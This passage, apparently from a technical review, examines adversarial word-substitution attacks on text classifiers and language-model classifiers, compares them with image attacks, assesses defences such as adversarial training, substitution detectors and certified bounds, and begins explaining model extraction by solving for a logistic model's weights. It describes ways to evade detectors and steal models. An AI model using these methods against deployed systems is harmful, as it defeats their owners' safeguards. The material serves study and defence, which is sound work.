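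The grammar checker LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of Genetic's. Many were errors people rarely make. In 3,115 pairs of texts, the checker found "a" or "an" before a plural 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered versions.

The third test used only the short MR texts. Workers saw original and altered texts in random order and judged which ones a computer had altered. They recognised 57% of the altered texts and wrongly marked 19% of the originals as altered, so they were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

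Morris and colleagues then built the stricter version of TextFooler mentioned earlier. It uses the same search but adds LanguageTool, which rejects any edit that introduces an error, and raises two similarity thresholds:

- For words, they asked people whether replacing one word with another generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. Based on the answers, they set the minimum cosine similarity at 0.9. They give TextFooler's own threshold as 0.5, though Jin and colleagues' paper has 0.7.
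- For sentences, they generated examples at five thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and had people rate 100 examples at each. They chose 0.98, where the raters agreed on average that the meaning was the same. These scores came from a version of BERT trained to judge similarity, so they are not on the same scale as those of TextFooler's encoder.

The table compares the two versions against BERT.

| Measure | Version | IMDB | Yelp | MR |
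|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating (1–5) | TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| | stricter | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Texts with added grammar errors | TextFooler | 52.8% | 61.2% | 28.3% |
| | stricter | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success rate | TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| | stricter | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |

An attack with a 10.6% success rate lowers a model's accuracy on MR from 86.0% to 76.9%, whereas the attack under the original constraints lowers it to 11.5%. The workers also found the stricter version's texts harder to recognise, with their accuracy falling from 69.2% to 58.8%. The absence of grammar errors is less impressive, because LanguageTool both filtered the texts and counted the errors. It also has trouble with MR, whose texts are entirely in lower case, so it may have missed errors there.

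Of ten randomly chosen MR texts, TextFooler changed the label of nine, and the version with stricter thresholds changed the label of one. In that film review, TextFooler changed "some clever bits" to "some clever smithereens", while the stricter version changed it to "some clever traits". The stricter thresholds excluded TextFooler's other successes, such as changing "hardly memorable" to "just memorable".

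These results show that most of TextFooler's reported success depended on substitutions that a typical rater would not clearly accept. They don't prove that valid adversarial examples exist for only 5–14% of texts. The true share could be higher, because a threshold based on average ratings also rejects some good synonyms, and both versions draw their candidates from the same embeddings. It could also be lower, because an average rating of about 4 allows for some examples that changed the meaning.

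The researchers also trained BERT on each version's adversarial examples. TextFooler produced 7,382 examples from 9,595 MR training texts, and the stricter version produced 825. Adding TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary texts, while adding the stricter ones slightly raised it. Neither set made the model significantly harder to attack. Jin and colleagues had reported an improvement, but results varied widely between training runs. Morris and colleagues suggest the earlier study may have trained only one model on each set.

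### Which constraint matters most

To separate the effects of the three filters, Morris and colleagues removed one at a time from the stricter attack.

| Filter removed | IMDB | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |

Without the word-similarity threshold, the attack regained all of its original success on IMDB, most of it on Yelp and over half of it on MR. This threshold determines how many candidate replacements the attack can try for each word. On MR, the stricter attack used an average of 27 queries per text, compared with 77 under TextFooler's constraints. Ranking the words of a 20-word snippet takes 21 queries, which leaves about six for testing replacements across the whole text.

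Removing the grammar checker raised success by about one percentage point or less, because the two similarity filters had already rejected most of the ungrammatical edits that would have fooled the model. The small increase doesn't show that TextFooler's edits are usually grammatical, since half of them added errors.

### Greedy and genetic search under equal constraints

Morris and colleagues tested whether TextFooler's reported lead over Genetic came from its search method or its constraints by running both search methods on 1,000 MR texts under each set of constraints.

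| Constraints | Search | Success | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | greedy | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler | genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| stricter | greedy | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| stricter | genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

Genetic search was slightly better under both sets of constraints, so TextFooler's apparent advantage came from its looser rules. Changing the constraints made a difference of more than 80 percentage points, compared with at most four for changing the search method. Genetic search needed at least 40 times as many queries.

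TextFooler's success rate is 91.1% here and 86.6% in the earlier table. The lower figure exactly matches the rate calculated from Jin and colleagues' published accuracies, so it probably comes from their experiment and the higher one from a new run.

### Success rates under a 10% cap

*OASIS*, from August 2026, tests label-only attacks that may send up to 1,000 queries and change at most 10% of the words. The altered text must have a sentence similarity of at least 0.9 to the original. The method runs up to three existing attacks in turn on the same text, stopping when one produces an acceptable result. There are seven attacks to choose from, which gives 210 possible sequences. The researchers used a genetic algorithm to search for sequences with high success and few changes, using 100 MR texts and BERT as the target. They then used one sequence, unchanged, on other models and datasets.

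| Dataset | DistilBERT | Qwen2.5, zero-shot | Qwen2.5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 44.8% | 48.7% | 42.0% |
| Yelp | 75.1% | 40.1% | 64.2% |
| AG News | 36.8% | 60.4% | 41.2% |
| Yahoo Answers | 61.2% | 51.5% | 56.5% |

"Zero-shot" means the researchers prompted the model to choose a label without training it for the task. The sequence beat the best single attack in every column, but only by 0.7 to 6.8 percentage points. An attacker using one method could therefore have achieved much of the same success.

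Judging whether fine-tuning helped Qwen2.5 requires accuracy as well as attack success rates. On Yahoo Answers, the attack succeeded slightly more often against the fine-tuned model. But Liang and colleagues, from the same research group, measured accuracies of 23.7% for zero-shot Qwen2.5 and 64.0% for the fine-tuned model. If the same accuracies apply here, the zero-shot model still labelled about 11% of the questions correctly after the attack, and the fine-tuned model about 28%. On Yelp, fine-tuning raised accuracy before the attack from 89.0% to 98.3% but lowered accuracy after the attack from about 53% to 35%.

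The 10% cap affects datasets unequally. It allows 13 changes in a Yelp review of average length, one change in a text of 10 to 19 words, and none in a text of under ten words. *OASIS* gives the average length of SST-2 texts as eight words, so the attack can't change a typical one, and its successes on SST-2 must come from longer texts. Against DistilBERT, successful edits there changed 6.9% of the words on average, or one word in 14 or 15. Liang and colleagues dealt with the same problem by selecting only SST-2 sentences with more than ten word pieces. A success rate for such a sample is weak evidence about short phrases, which a one-word edit can change completely.

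Even these limits let through ungrammatical texts. One accepted example from SST-2 begins "warmly found in its ability to spoof both black and white stereotypes". Another begins "coldly are now two signs", where the original presumably had "there are now two signs". The limits include no test of grammar, and changing one word in a long sentence barely changes its embedding. For the second text, the similarity test rejected "harshly are now" and "roughly are now" but accepted "coldly are now", although all three are equally ungrammatical. *OASIS* measures quality only by similarity and the share of changed words, so its success rates don't show how many of the altered texts a reader would accept.

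### More success with fewer constraints

Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, present GAversary, a genetic attack that can see the model's scores. It picks a random word other than a stop word and uses embeddings of up to four words on either side to find replacements that suit the context. It then inserts the one that moves the scores furthest towards a wrong label. Unlike many earlier attacks, it doesn't filter replacements by part of speech or require a minimum similarity.

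The researchers compared it with BAE and A2T, an attack that ranks words by gradient. These are the results for BERT on MR, where the original accuracy was 84.2%.

| Attack | After-attack accuracy | Success rate (calculated) | Words changed | Sentence similarity | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 59.8% | 29% | 12.0% | 0.87 | 18 |
| BAE | 36.5% | 57% | 13.7% | 0.85 | 63 |
| GAversary | 19.5% | 77% | 20.7% | 0.84 | 133 |

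On AG News, GAversary also lowered BERT's accuracy more than the other attacks in the study, but only from 95.1% to 73.2%. TextFooler, which the study doesn't include, had already caused a larger drop on MR in 2019 with fewer changes.

GAversary changed 50% more words than BAE, yet their similarity scores differ by only 0.01. The examples suggest a larger loss of quality than that difference indicates. In one film review, GAversary changed "some of the figures from the real-life story" to "some of the numerals", using a synonym for the wrong sense of "figures". The edited review also contains the ungrammatical phrase "describes themselves", which refers to the figures. In another review, "cascade over the screen" became "cascade over per screen". Singh and colleagues report that GAversary and A2T both replaced "the" with "per" several times. They recommend GAversary for security tests in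 which exposing weaknesses matters more than realistic text.

### Language models used as classifiers

Whether a small language model is harder to attack than BERT depends on the dataset. With 100 label-only queries, Liang and colleagues succeeded less often against fine-tuned Qwen2.5 than against BERT on MR (32.1% vs. 47.5% of texts) and Yelp (3.9% vs. 9.7%), about equally often on SST-2 (29.6% vs. 30.6%), and more often on Yahoo Answers (46.2% vs. 39.7%). On SST-2, the attack succeeded more often against zero-shot prompted models, with rates of 52.6% for Qwen2.5 and 54.6% for Gemma 3, a Google model with a billion parameters.

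A prompted model can also be harder to attack than BERT. *LBA* reports label-only attacks on BERT and on a prompted GPT-4o model, with 50 queries for each MR text and 200 for each Yelp review. The success rate fell from 90.7% against BERT to 71.7% against GPT-4o on MR, and from 97.1% to 50.7% on Yelp. Successful attacks on GPT-4o also changed more words. On Yelp, the method that changed the fewest words altered 22% of them, compared with 8% against BERT, and the other methods altered 31–35%. The share of valid examples may well be lower against GPT-4o because of these extra changes, but the volunteers who checked labels saw only texts from the attacks on BERT.

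Two studies from autumn 2026 tested the same version of Jev, the typed decision model, and reported very different attack success rates. Lan and colleagues attacked it with eight methods, including TextFooler, SememePSO, the typo attack Charmer and several that alter whole sentences. They counted a text as a success if any of the eight methods produced a version that changed Jev's answer. In a sample of 50 SST-2 texts, the attacks succeeded on 93.9% of the texts that Jev had labelled correctly.

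They then had two other language models label each altered text and kept only successes where both gave the original answer. This reduced the rate to 73.5%. When they sent the same altered texts to OpenJEV, another decision model, the check reduced the attack's success rate from 64.6% to 16.7%. Across all their datasets, which cover tasks from spam detection to choosing software tools, the success rate against Jev fell from 69.7% to 36.6%. The check can also remove valid examples, because a text that fools Jev may fool one of the checking models for the same reason.

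Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JevAdvBench*, found that synonym substitution, paraphrasing and reordering the answer options each changed at most 9.1% of Jev's correct decisions. Because Jev's answers can vary between identical requests, the researchers also sent unchanged questions again, which changed 0.17% of the decisions. A language model proposed the synonyms, and other models reviewed the word-substitution variants, keeping the 69% they judged to have the same correct answer.

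The gap between 73.5% and 9.1% has several likely causes. Hu and colleagues report each method separately, while Lan and colleagues combine eight methods, some of which introduce typos. The questions also differ. Hu and colleagues used topics such as customer support and content moderation, and Lan and colleagues' sentiment figure comes from a few dozen short film reviews. The choice of questions also favoured Jev in the lower result. For 586 of the 862 questions, the reference answer was one that Jev had given consistently in ten runs, and such stable answers are probably harder to change.

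## How evasion of text models compares with attacks on image models

Attacks on text classifiers draw heavily on research on images, where an attacker can make an undefended classifier mislabel almost any photograph without visibly altering it. Text may be safer because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel, but that depends on which steps of the image attacks have a counterpart in text.

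### A gradient attack on an image

Each pixel in a colour image has three numbers from 0 to 255, for its red, green and blue. An image of 32 by 32 pixels, a common size in research, therefore has 3,072 numbers. The attacker is usually allowed to change each number by at most a limit, written ε. A typical limit is 8 levels, a change that is hard to see.

The earliest of these attacks solved a slow optimisation problem for every image. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, this cost led researchers to a much simpler procedure, the fast gradient sign method. It changes the image by

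η = ε × sign(gradient of the loss),

where the gradient is the one that HotFlip uses, but taken over pixel values. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so every number moves by the full 8 levels in whichever direction makes the model more wrong.

These small changes add up. Suppose an image model calculates a weighted sum of its inputs, as the toy sentiment model does, and uses pixel values divided by 255. A change of 8 levels is then 0.031. If the weights have an average size of 0.01, changing one number moves the score by about 0.0003. But all 3,072 changes push the score in the same direction, so together they move it by about 0.96, enough to raise a probability from 0.38 to 0.61.

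In a neural network the gradient changes as the image changes, so one large step may overshoot. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps:

1. Calculate the gradient for the current version of the image.
2. Move every number by a small amount, say 2 levels, in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a number is now more than 8 levels from its original value, set it back to the 8-level limit. Also bring any number below 0 or above 255 back into that range.
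4. Repeat, often ten times or more.

The third step is the projection. A number that started at 100 and has climbed to 110 goes back to 108. (The attack climbs towards a higher loss, so "ascent" would be a better name.)

### Counting the variants

With a limit of 8 levels, each number in the image has 17 possible values (the original, eight lower and eight higher). If we ignore the numbers close to 0 or 255, a 32 by 32 image has 17³⁰⁷² variants, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰. The 20-word text from the earlier section on search, with ten replacements for each word, has fewer than 10²¹ variants. A 215-word film review has about 10²²⁴ under the same assumption, and a 10% cap on changed words reduces this to about 10⁵⁰.

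The image attacker has far more possible variants to choose from, but no attacker tries them all, so a model's safety depends on how far the permitted edits can move the score. An image attack adds up thousands of tiny effects. A text attack makes only a few edits, but each has a much larger effect. In the toy review, "a dull film with one funny scene", changing "dull" to "tedious" raises the score by 0.7, which is almost three quarters of the shift produced by all 3,072 pixel changes above.

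### Does discreteness protect text?

The argument that text models are safer than image models is that an attacker on text has no gradient over words, can't take an arbitrarily small step, has no measure of distance that matches perception, and has few positions to edit. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) and the 2019 survey of text attacks both discuss the first three differences, but as reasons why image attacks need adapting, not as evidence that text models are safe.

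Text and stored images are both discrete, but the permitted values are farther apart in text, which makes it harder to use gradients to attack a text model. The model has a gradient with respect to a word's embedding, but following it usually leads to a list of numbers that matches no word. Moving from there to the nearest real word can undo the attack completely. An image attacker also calculates with fractions and has to round the result, because pixel values are whole numbers, but rounding moves each value by at most half a level and rarely undoes the attack.

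Words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts, so text attacks either adapt the gradient or avoid it. HotFlip uses the gradient only to choose among real words, GBDA replaces the choice of words with probabilities that the gradient can adjust, and TextFooler uses no gradient.

The second premise does protect some texts. In the earlier example where the toy review started at −0.8, "tedious" fell just short of changing the label, and no slightly milder word was available to make up the difference. An image attacker that close to success can usually spread the remaining change over many pixels.

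Character edits are the usual way around the lack of small steps in text, since changing one letter is a smaller step than changing a word. They can work well, as Charmer's high success rate shows. But even a one-letter edit can greatly change the model's input, because it can change how BERT splits the word into pieces. Wang and colleagues point out that images from different sources all use values from 0 to 255, while collections of text can have different vocabularies. A typo can produce a combination of pieces that the model never saw in training, whereas an altered pixel still has a value that it saw. The lack of small steps can therefore help the attacker. Readers can see a typo, but they often read jumbled letters without trouble.

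On the third premise, none of the common distances between texts matches what readers notice. Jaccard similarity, for example, divides the number of words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in both. Changing "dull" to "tedious" in the toy review gives 6/8 = 0.75, and so does changing "dull" to "great", which reverses the meaning. Word mover's distance is better in principle because it measures how far the embeddings of one text's words must move to reach those of the other, but embeddings often place antonyms close together.

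The pixel limit is also imperfect, but it mostly errs by excluding some valid adversarial examples. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change many of its pixel values by far more than 8 levels, so the limit excludes it, though nobody would notice the shift. Nearly every image within the limit looks the same as the original. Measures of text distance also exclude good edits, but they admit bad ones too.

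Checking whether an altered text still makes sense is more of a problem for researchers than for attackers. Researchers who need to test thousands of texts depend on an automatic measure, but an attacker who wants to get one review past a filter can read the candidates and choose a sensible one.

The fourth premise is the most convincing, at least for short texts. In *Adversarial Robustness of Visual Dialog*, Yu and Rieser (2022) attacked ten models that answer questions about a picture by ranking 100 possible answers. The questions averaged 6.2 words. In "Is it sunny?", an attack that leaves stop words alone can change only "sunny". Under TextFooler's attack, the models ranked the correct answer first for 12% to 23% fewer questions, depending on the model. On film-review snippets, which average about 20 words, TextFooler changed BERT's label for 87% of the texts that BERT had labelled correctly.

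The two tasks are too different to compare precisely, and even the lower figure includes some harmless changes. In one case, a model's answer went from "No pets or people" to "No", which means much the same in context. Still, a six-word question gives an attacker few words to change.

A full-length review does not have this protection because it has dozens of words an attacker can change. An attacker who is allowed to insert words also isn't limited to the existing positions.

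### Measured success against undefended models

Guo and colleagues write that image attacks can consistently reduce a model's accuracy to 0 on almost all computer vision tasks, while BERT-Attack only reduces BERT's accuracy on AG News from 94.2% to 10.6%. Their own attack, GBDA, reduces it to 2.5%. They took the image figure from a 2018 survey, so they didn't measure both kinds of attack under matched conditions.

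Part of the gap comes from how much access the attacker has to the target model. Gradient attacks on images and GBDA use the model's weights, but BERT-Attack uses only its scores. When Guo and colleagues prepared altered texts against GPT-2 and sent them to BERT, using only BERT's labels to decide when to stop, BERT's accuracy was 8.8%. An attacker who has the weights can therefore come within a few percentage points of the image result.

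Older text models resist attacks no better than image models do. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, attacked a convolutional network and a BiLSTM (an LSTM that reads text in both directions) on 1,000 IMDB reviews that each model had labelled correctly. After attacks with WordNet synonyms, counter-fitted embeddings or HowNet, the models labelled only 0.2% to 2.6% of the reviews correctly.

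The same attacks do much less damage under tighter rules. Li and colleagues required BERT-Attack to keep sentence similarity at or above 0.84, change at most 30% of words, consider at most 50 candidates per word and stay within a query limit that grew with text length. The attack then reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News to 27.2%, instead of 10.6%. TextFooler's success rate fell to between 5% and 14% when its thresholds were matched to human judgement, as the previous section described.

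Success against image models depends on the constraint too. No attack can succeed with a limit of 0 levels, while a limit of 128 lets an attacker turn every image into the same grey square, so that no classifier can do better than guess. Researchers choose a single number between these extremes, and those who all use 8 levels can compare their results. Constraints on text attacks combine several tests, and researchers have not settled on common thresholds for them.

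Success rates for image and text attacks also measure different things. Nearly every success under a small pixel limit is a real error, because the altered image still shows the same object. The reader studies described earlier found that many successes against text models are not real errors. The datasets also differ, and a sentiment model with two labels has only one possible wrong label for each text.

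A fairer test would attack one system through both an image and a text, with edits that people find equally easy to notice. Yu and Rieser studied models that accept both kinds of input, but altered only the text. Their results still suggest that using more inputs can limit the loss of accuracy. The model that used the picture but not the earlier conversation lost the most accuracy under TextFooler, falling from 46.6% to 36.1%, while a version that also read the conversation fell from 50.0% to 43.1%. People who judged the altered questions could also use the picture, because a substitute that looks acceptable on its own may not fit what the picture shows.

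### Training on attacks

The main defence in both fields is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the correct answers. For images, training looks for weights that minimise

the average over training images of max J(x + η, y), where the maximum covers every change η within the limit.

Here J is the loss, x is the image and y is its correct label. The inner maximization is the attacker's problem, which training approximately solves by running PGD on each image. Ten PGD steps per image make training take roughly ten times as long.

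Defences for image models help a great deal but don't solve the problem. In 2024, the best entries on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image defences, correctly labelled a little over 70% of small colour images under attacks that could change each colour value by up to 8 levels on a 0-to-255 scale. An undefended model would label almost none of them correctly.

With text, the developer must choose what to train on. Real altered texts match what an attacker would send, but finding them requires a separate search for each text. Small changes to the embeddings take much less computation to find, because PGD works on embeddings just as it does on pixels, but the changed embeddings don't correspond to actual words. A third approach trains on mixtures of a word's embedding and those of its synonyms, which keeps the changes near words that an attacker might use.

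Li and colleagues compared the first two on AG News. They did not let any defence see the attackers' synonym lists.

| Training | Original accuracy | After TextFooler | After TextBugger | After BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% |
| with real altered texts | 94.4% | 38.6% | 43.3% | 42.9% |
| PGD on embeddings | 94.7% | 24.8% | 26.7% | 39.4% |

Training on real altered texts doubled accuracy under TextFooler, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary texts. PGD on embeddings helped much less against two of the three attacks, probably because the permitted changes were small compared with the distance between a word and its substitutes. In line with this, Li and colleagues got better results from another embedding method, FreeLB, when they let it search further from the original embedding. Their version beat the best earlier defence by 13.6 percentage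 points under TextFooler and slightly improved accuracy on ordinary texts.

In Bouri and colleagues' experiments, models trained on mixtures of synonyms with a method called ASCC still classified 74% to 77% of IMDB reviews correctly under the three attacks that had almost completely defeated the ordinary models. The training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by about five percentage points.

The developer of a text classifier may train it against one kind of change and then face another, a problem the standard image tests leave out. In those tests, the developer trains against changes of up to 8 levels and the attacker keeps to the same limit. A text attacker can use a different dictionary from the developer's or switch from synonyms to typos. Training BERT on Charmer's character edits, for example, left TextFooler's success rate at 95%.

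### Detecting substituted words

The owner of a text model can also leave it as it is and screen the incoming texts. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, make use of a network that already knows how to recognise replaced words. The network is part of ELECTRA, a language model from 2020. During ELECTRA's pretraining, one network fills hidden positions in a text with plausible words, and a second network learns to tell which words are original and which are replacements. The detector uses the second network without any further training:

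1. Estimate the probability that each piece of the text is a replacement.
2. Hide the five most suspicious pieces.
3. Send both the full text and the version with hidden pieces to the target model.
4. Square the change in the probability of the label that the full text received, and raise an alarm if the result exceeds 0.09, which corresponds to a change of 0.3.

The method assumes that an adversarial example depends on a few carefully chosen words, so hiding them should restore the original label. In one news item, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", which changed the target model's label from "science and technology" to "world". The detector hid most of the substituted pieces, and the model returned to the original label with a probability of 0.96.

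Zhu and colleagues tested the detector on AG News, IMDB and Yelp texts altered by four attacks on BERT. At a threshold that falsely flagged 10% of unaltered texts, the detector caught 96.3% to 100% of the altered ones. Perplexity, the simpler test of whether a text is probable English, caught 14% to 70%.

One of the four attacks was the stricter version of TextFooler, whose texts people had found hard to tell from the originals. Perplexity-based detection caught at most 31% of these texts, while RTD-Guard caught at least 96%. Evidently, a replacement word can seem natural to a reader and still be detected by a network trained to spot replacements.

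A false alarm rate of 10% is high for a service that receives few attacks. If 100 out of 10,000 texts are altered, the detector will catch about 98 of them but also flag 990 of the 9,900 ordinary texts, so only about one alarm in eleven will be correct. Detection may be even harder for short texts. The three datasets have median lengths of 44 to 161 words, whereas hiding five pieces of the seven-word toy review would remove most of the information the model uses to label it.

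The test also used attacks that ignored the detector. The ELECTRA network is freely available, so an attacker could run it on each candidate text and reject any substitute that looks suspicious. Defences for image models have often failed against attackers who knew about them, so the high detection rates are weak evidence that the detector would catch a determined attacker. Attackers can also make a detector raise an alarm when the classifier's answer is correct. Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, did this by inserting words into the text, which lowered the accuracy of three detectors by 20 to 71 percentage points.

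### Proving that no permitted edit works

Surviving an attack doesn't prove that a model is safe, because a better attack might succeed. A certified defence aims to prove that no permitted edit can change the label of a given text. The discreteness of text helps, because an attacker limited to a finite candidate set can produce only finitely many altered texts. The owner can sometimes check them all, as with the 19,201 versions of the 20-word text with at most two changes.

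For longer texts, the defender can calculate bounds instead. Interval bound propagation takes the lowest and highest value of each input number and calculates lower and upper bounds on the outputs of each layer in turn. If the correct label still scores highest in the worst case, this proves that no input within those ranges is misclassified.

The toy model needs only one layer of this calculation. Suppose an attacker is allowed to change "dull" to "tedious" and "film" to "movie". The word "movie" has weight 0.

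| Text | Lowest score | Highest score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a dull film | −1.8 | −1.0 | always negative |
| a dull film with one funny scene | −0.6 | +0.2 | not certified |

The range for the first text stays below 0, so no combination of these swaps can make it positive. The range for the second crosses 0, and the adversarial example with "tedious" has the highest score.

The ranges that interval arithmetic gives for a neural network are usually too wide. The network represents each word as a list of numbers, and the calculation allows for every combination of the lowest and highest values, including combinations that match no word. Further layers add to the error because the calculation doesn't track how quantities are related. If x lies between 0 and 1, for example, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, though it is always 0. The method therefore fails to certify many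 texts whose classification no attack could change.

Interval training keeps a network's ranges narrow, but it limits what the network can learn. In Bouri and colleagues' comparison on IMDB, it lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89.7% to 81.7% for the convolutional network and from 89.1% to 77.6% for the BiLSTM.

Randomised smoothing works with any kind of model. The defender makes many random variations of the text, labels each one and takes the most common answer. One version of the method hides most of the words at random. Suppose a text has 40 words and each copy shows only four of them. If an attacker changes two words, the probability that neither appears in a given copy is

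(36 × 35)/(40 × 39) = 0.81.

The attack can therefore affect at most about 19% of the copies. If 70% of the copies of the original text get the correct label, more than half will still get it after any two substitutions. The defender estimates these shares from a random sample, so the result holds only with high probability. The method takes a lot of computation because every answer requires many runs of the model, and a model that sees four words out of 40 will make more mistakes on ordinary texts.

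When a defence hides words at random, its proof covers any replacement words. Most certified defences for text require the defender to know in advance which replacements the attacker might use. If the proof covers only eight neighbours of each word, for example, it gives no guarantee against other replacements. Li and colleagues call this requirement unrealistic, since a defender can't control which dictionary an attacker uses.

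The candidate set can also be too broad. If it lists "great" as a replacement for "dull", a model with a certificate for "a dull film" must also label "a great film" negative, so the certificate guarantees a mistake. Wang and colleagues recommend testing models on small edits that change the correct label as well as edits that don't, which would expose this problem.

The same kind of proof works for images, but it starts with a range for each pixel value, from 8 levels below the original to 8 levels above. The calculation then proceeds layer by layer as before. The image defender at least knows that these ranges cover everything the agreed constraint allows.

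#### The figures for S-GBT

The term "certified" doesn't always mean that someone has carried out such a proof. Bouri and colleagues describe their method, the smooth growth bound tensor or S-GBT, as a certified defence and report a certified accuracy of 90.7% on questions from Yahoo Answers. It limits how much a network's output can change when its input moves by δ:

change in output ≤ Σ Mⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σ Tⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|.

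Each Mⱼ is an upper limit on the output's slope with respect to one input number, and each Tⱼₖ is an upper limit on how fast the slopes change. Training adds all these limits to the loss as a penalty, which pushes the network towards gentle slopes and low curvature.

The formula adds a second sum to the bound in an earlier method from the same group, the growth bound matrix, or GBM (Bouri and Saoud, 2025, *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*). This weakens the guarantee for any particular network. Suppose there is one input number, the slope never exceeds 3, the curvature never exceeds 4, and a substitution moves the input by 0.5. GBM limits the change in the output to 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. S-GBT limits it to 1.5 + ½ × 4 × 0.25 = 2.0. If the correct label leads by 1.8, only the GBM bound proves that it will stay ahead. Any benefit of S-GBT must therefore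 come from its effect on training.

The 90.7% does not come from the formula. It is the share of 1,000 correctly labelled questions for which the model's answer survived one particular attack, SememePSO's swarm search. Such a figure can be too high but not too low:

certified accuracy ≤ accuracy under the worst permitted edit ≤ accuracy after a particular attack,

provided that all three use the same texts and the same permitted edits. The earlier method has the same problem, since the 84.3% that Bouri and Saoud call certified on IMDB matches the GBM result under the swarm attack in the later paper.

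The selection of texts also explains how the figure can exceed the model's ordinary accuracy of 63.3%. Multiplying the figure by the ordinary accuracy gives the after-attack accuracy. The table gives this product for both methods, assuming that the S-GBT paper's definition applies to both.

| Dataset | Network | Method | Original accuracy | Survived the attack | After-attack accuracy (calculated) |
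|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | convolutional | GBM | 90.2% | 84.3% | 76.0% |
| | | S-GBT | 79.4% | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| IMDB | BiLSTM | GBM | 89.6% | 84.3% | 75.5% |
| | | S-GBT | 88.4% | 92.4% | 81.7% |
| Yahoo Answers | convolutional | GBM | 72.8% | 67.3% | 49.0% |
| | | S-GBT | 63.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |
| Yahoo Answers | BiLSTM | GBM | 73.0% | 68.6% | 50.1% |
| | | S-GBT | 66.4% | 89.8% | 59.6% |

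S-GBT's reported lead of 23.4 percentage points on Yahoo Answers shrinks to about eight. On IMDB with a convolutional network, S-GBT falls slightly behind the older method because it mislabels many more reviews before any attack. Both methods still do far better than an undefended network, which would label under 5% of the texts correctly after the same attack. But these results come from adversarial testing, so a stronger search or a larger candidate set could lower them.

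## What counts as a copy, and how a linear sentiment model is recovered

An evasion attack succeeds when the target model mislabels a text. Success is harder to define for extraction, because a copy can match its target in some respects but not others.

### Three standards for a copy

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, separate three goals:

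- Accuracy is the share of test texts that the extracted model labels correctly.
- Agreement is the share of test texts on which the extracted model and the target model give the same label, right or wrong. Jagielski and colleagues call this fidelity, as do Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*.
- Functional equivalence means that the two models give the same answer to every possible input, including texts that nobody would write.

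Suppose a target sentiment model mislabels the first ten of 100 test reviews. The table compares three possible copies.

| Model | Reviews it mislabels | Accuracy | Agreement with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| target | 1–10 | 90% | |
| copy A | 1–10 | 90% | 100% |
| copy B | 11–20 | 90% | 80% |
| copy C | none | 100% | 90% |

Copies A and B are equally accurate, but B disagrees with the target on 20 reviews. With two labels, two models disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, so two models with 90% accuracy can agree on 80% to 100% of the texts. Copy C is the most accurate model in the table, but another copy agrees with the target more often.

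Someone who wants to stop paying for the service should prefer copy C, since they gain nothing by reproducing the target's mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues call this motive theft. They call the other main motive reconnaissance, studying the copy in order to attack the target. An evader needs agreement with the target because the evader hopes to find the target's mistakes.

A copy that agrees with the target on ordinary reviews may still mislead an evader. Suppose a copy of the toy sentiment model has every weight right except that it gives "uninspired" −1.5 instead of −0.1. If the word appears in none of the test reviews, agreement is 100%. But the target scores "an uninspired film with one funny scene" at +1.0, and the copy scores it at −0.4. An evader who tested substitutions on the copy would reject this one, even though it works on the target. Jagielski and colleagues therefore suggest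 that someone preparing adversarial examples should care about agreement on altered inputs.

The difference can be large. They trained several networks on the same set of clothing photographs, labeled by a target network, and varied only the random starting weights and the order of the training data. The networks agreed on 93.4% of ordinary test images but only 67.1% of images altered to fool the target. Fixing both sources of randomness raised the figures only to 93.7% and 73.6%, because the graphics processors' arithmetic was not perfectly repeatable.

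Functional equivalence removes this problem because it guarantees 100% agreement on any set of texts. Equivalent models can still have different weights. In many neural networks, for example, doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out changes none of the answers. Researchers often also allow for small numerical errors. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) counts two networks as equivalent if their scores differ by at most ε on at least a share 1 − ξ of the inputs, with ξ = 0 allowing no exceptions.

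### Solving for the weights

For a logistic model, an attacker with score access can achieve functional equivalence by solving simultaneous equations. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, start from the formula that turns a score into a probability and run it backwards. If the model returns a probability p for a text, then

b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d = ln(p/(1 − p)).

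The attacker wrote the text, so they know every x and can compute the right-hand side from the answer. Each answer therefore gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, the intercept b and the d weights. To solve for them, the attacker needs d + 1 linearly independent equations.

The toy model has six word weights and an intercept, so seven queries are enough to recover it. The table gives the probabilities to three decimals, and the last column shows what the attacker would calculate if the model returned only two.

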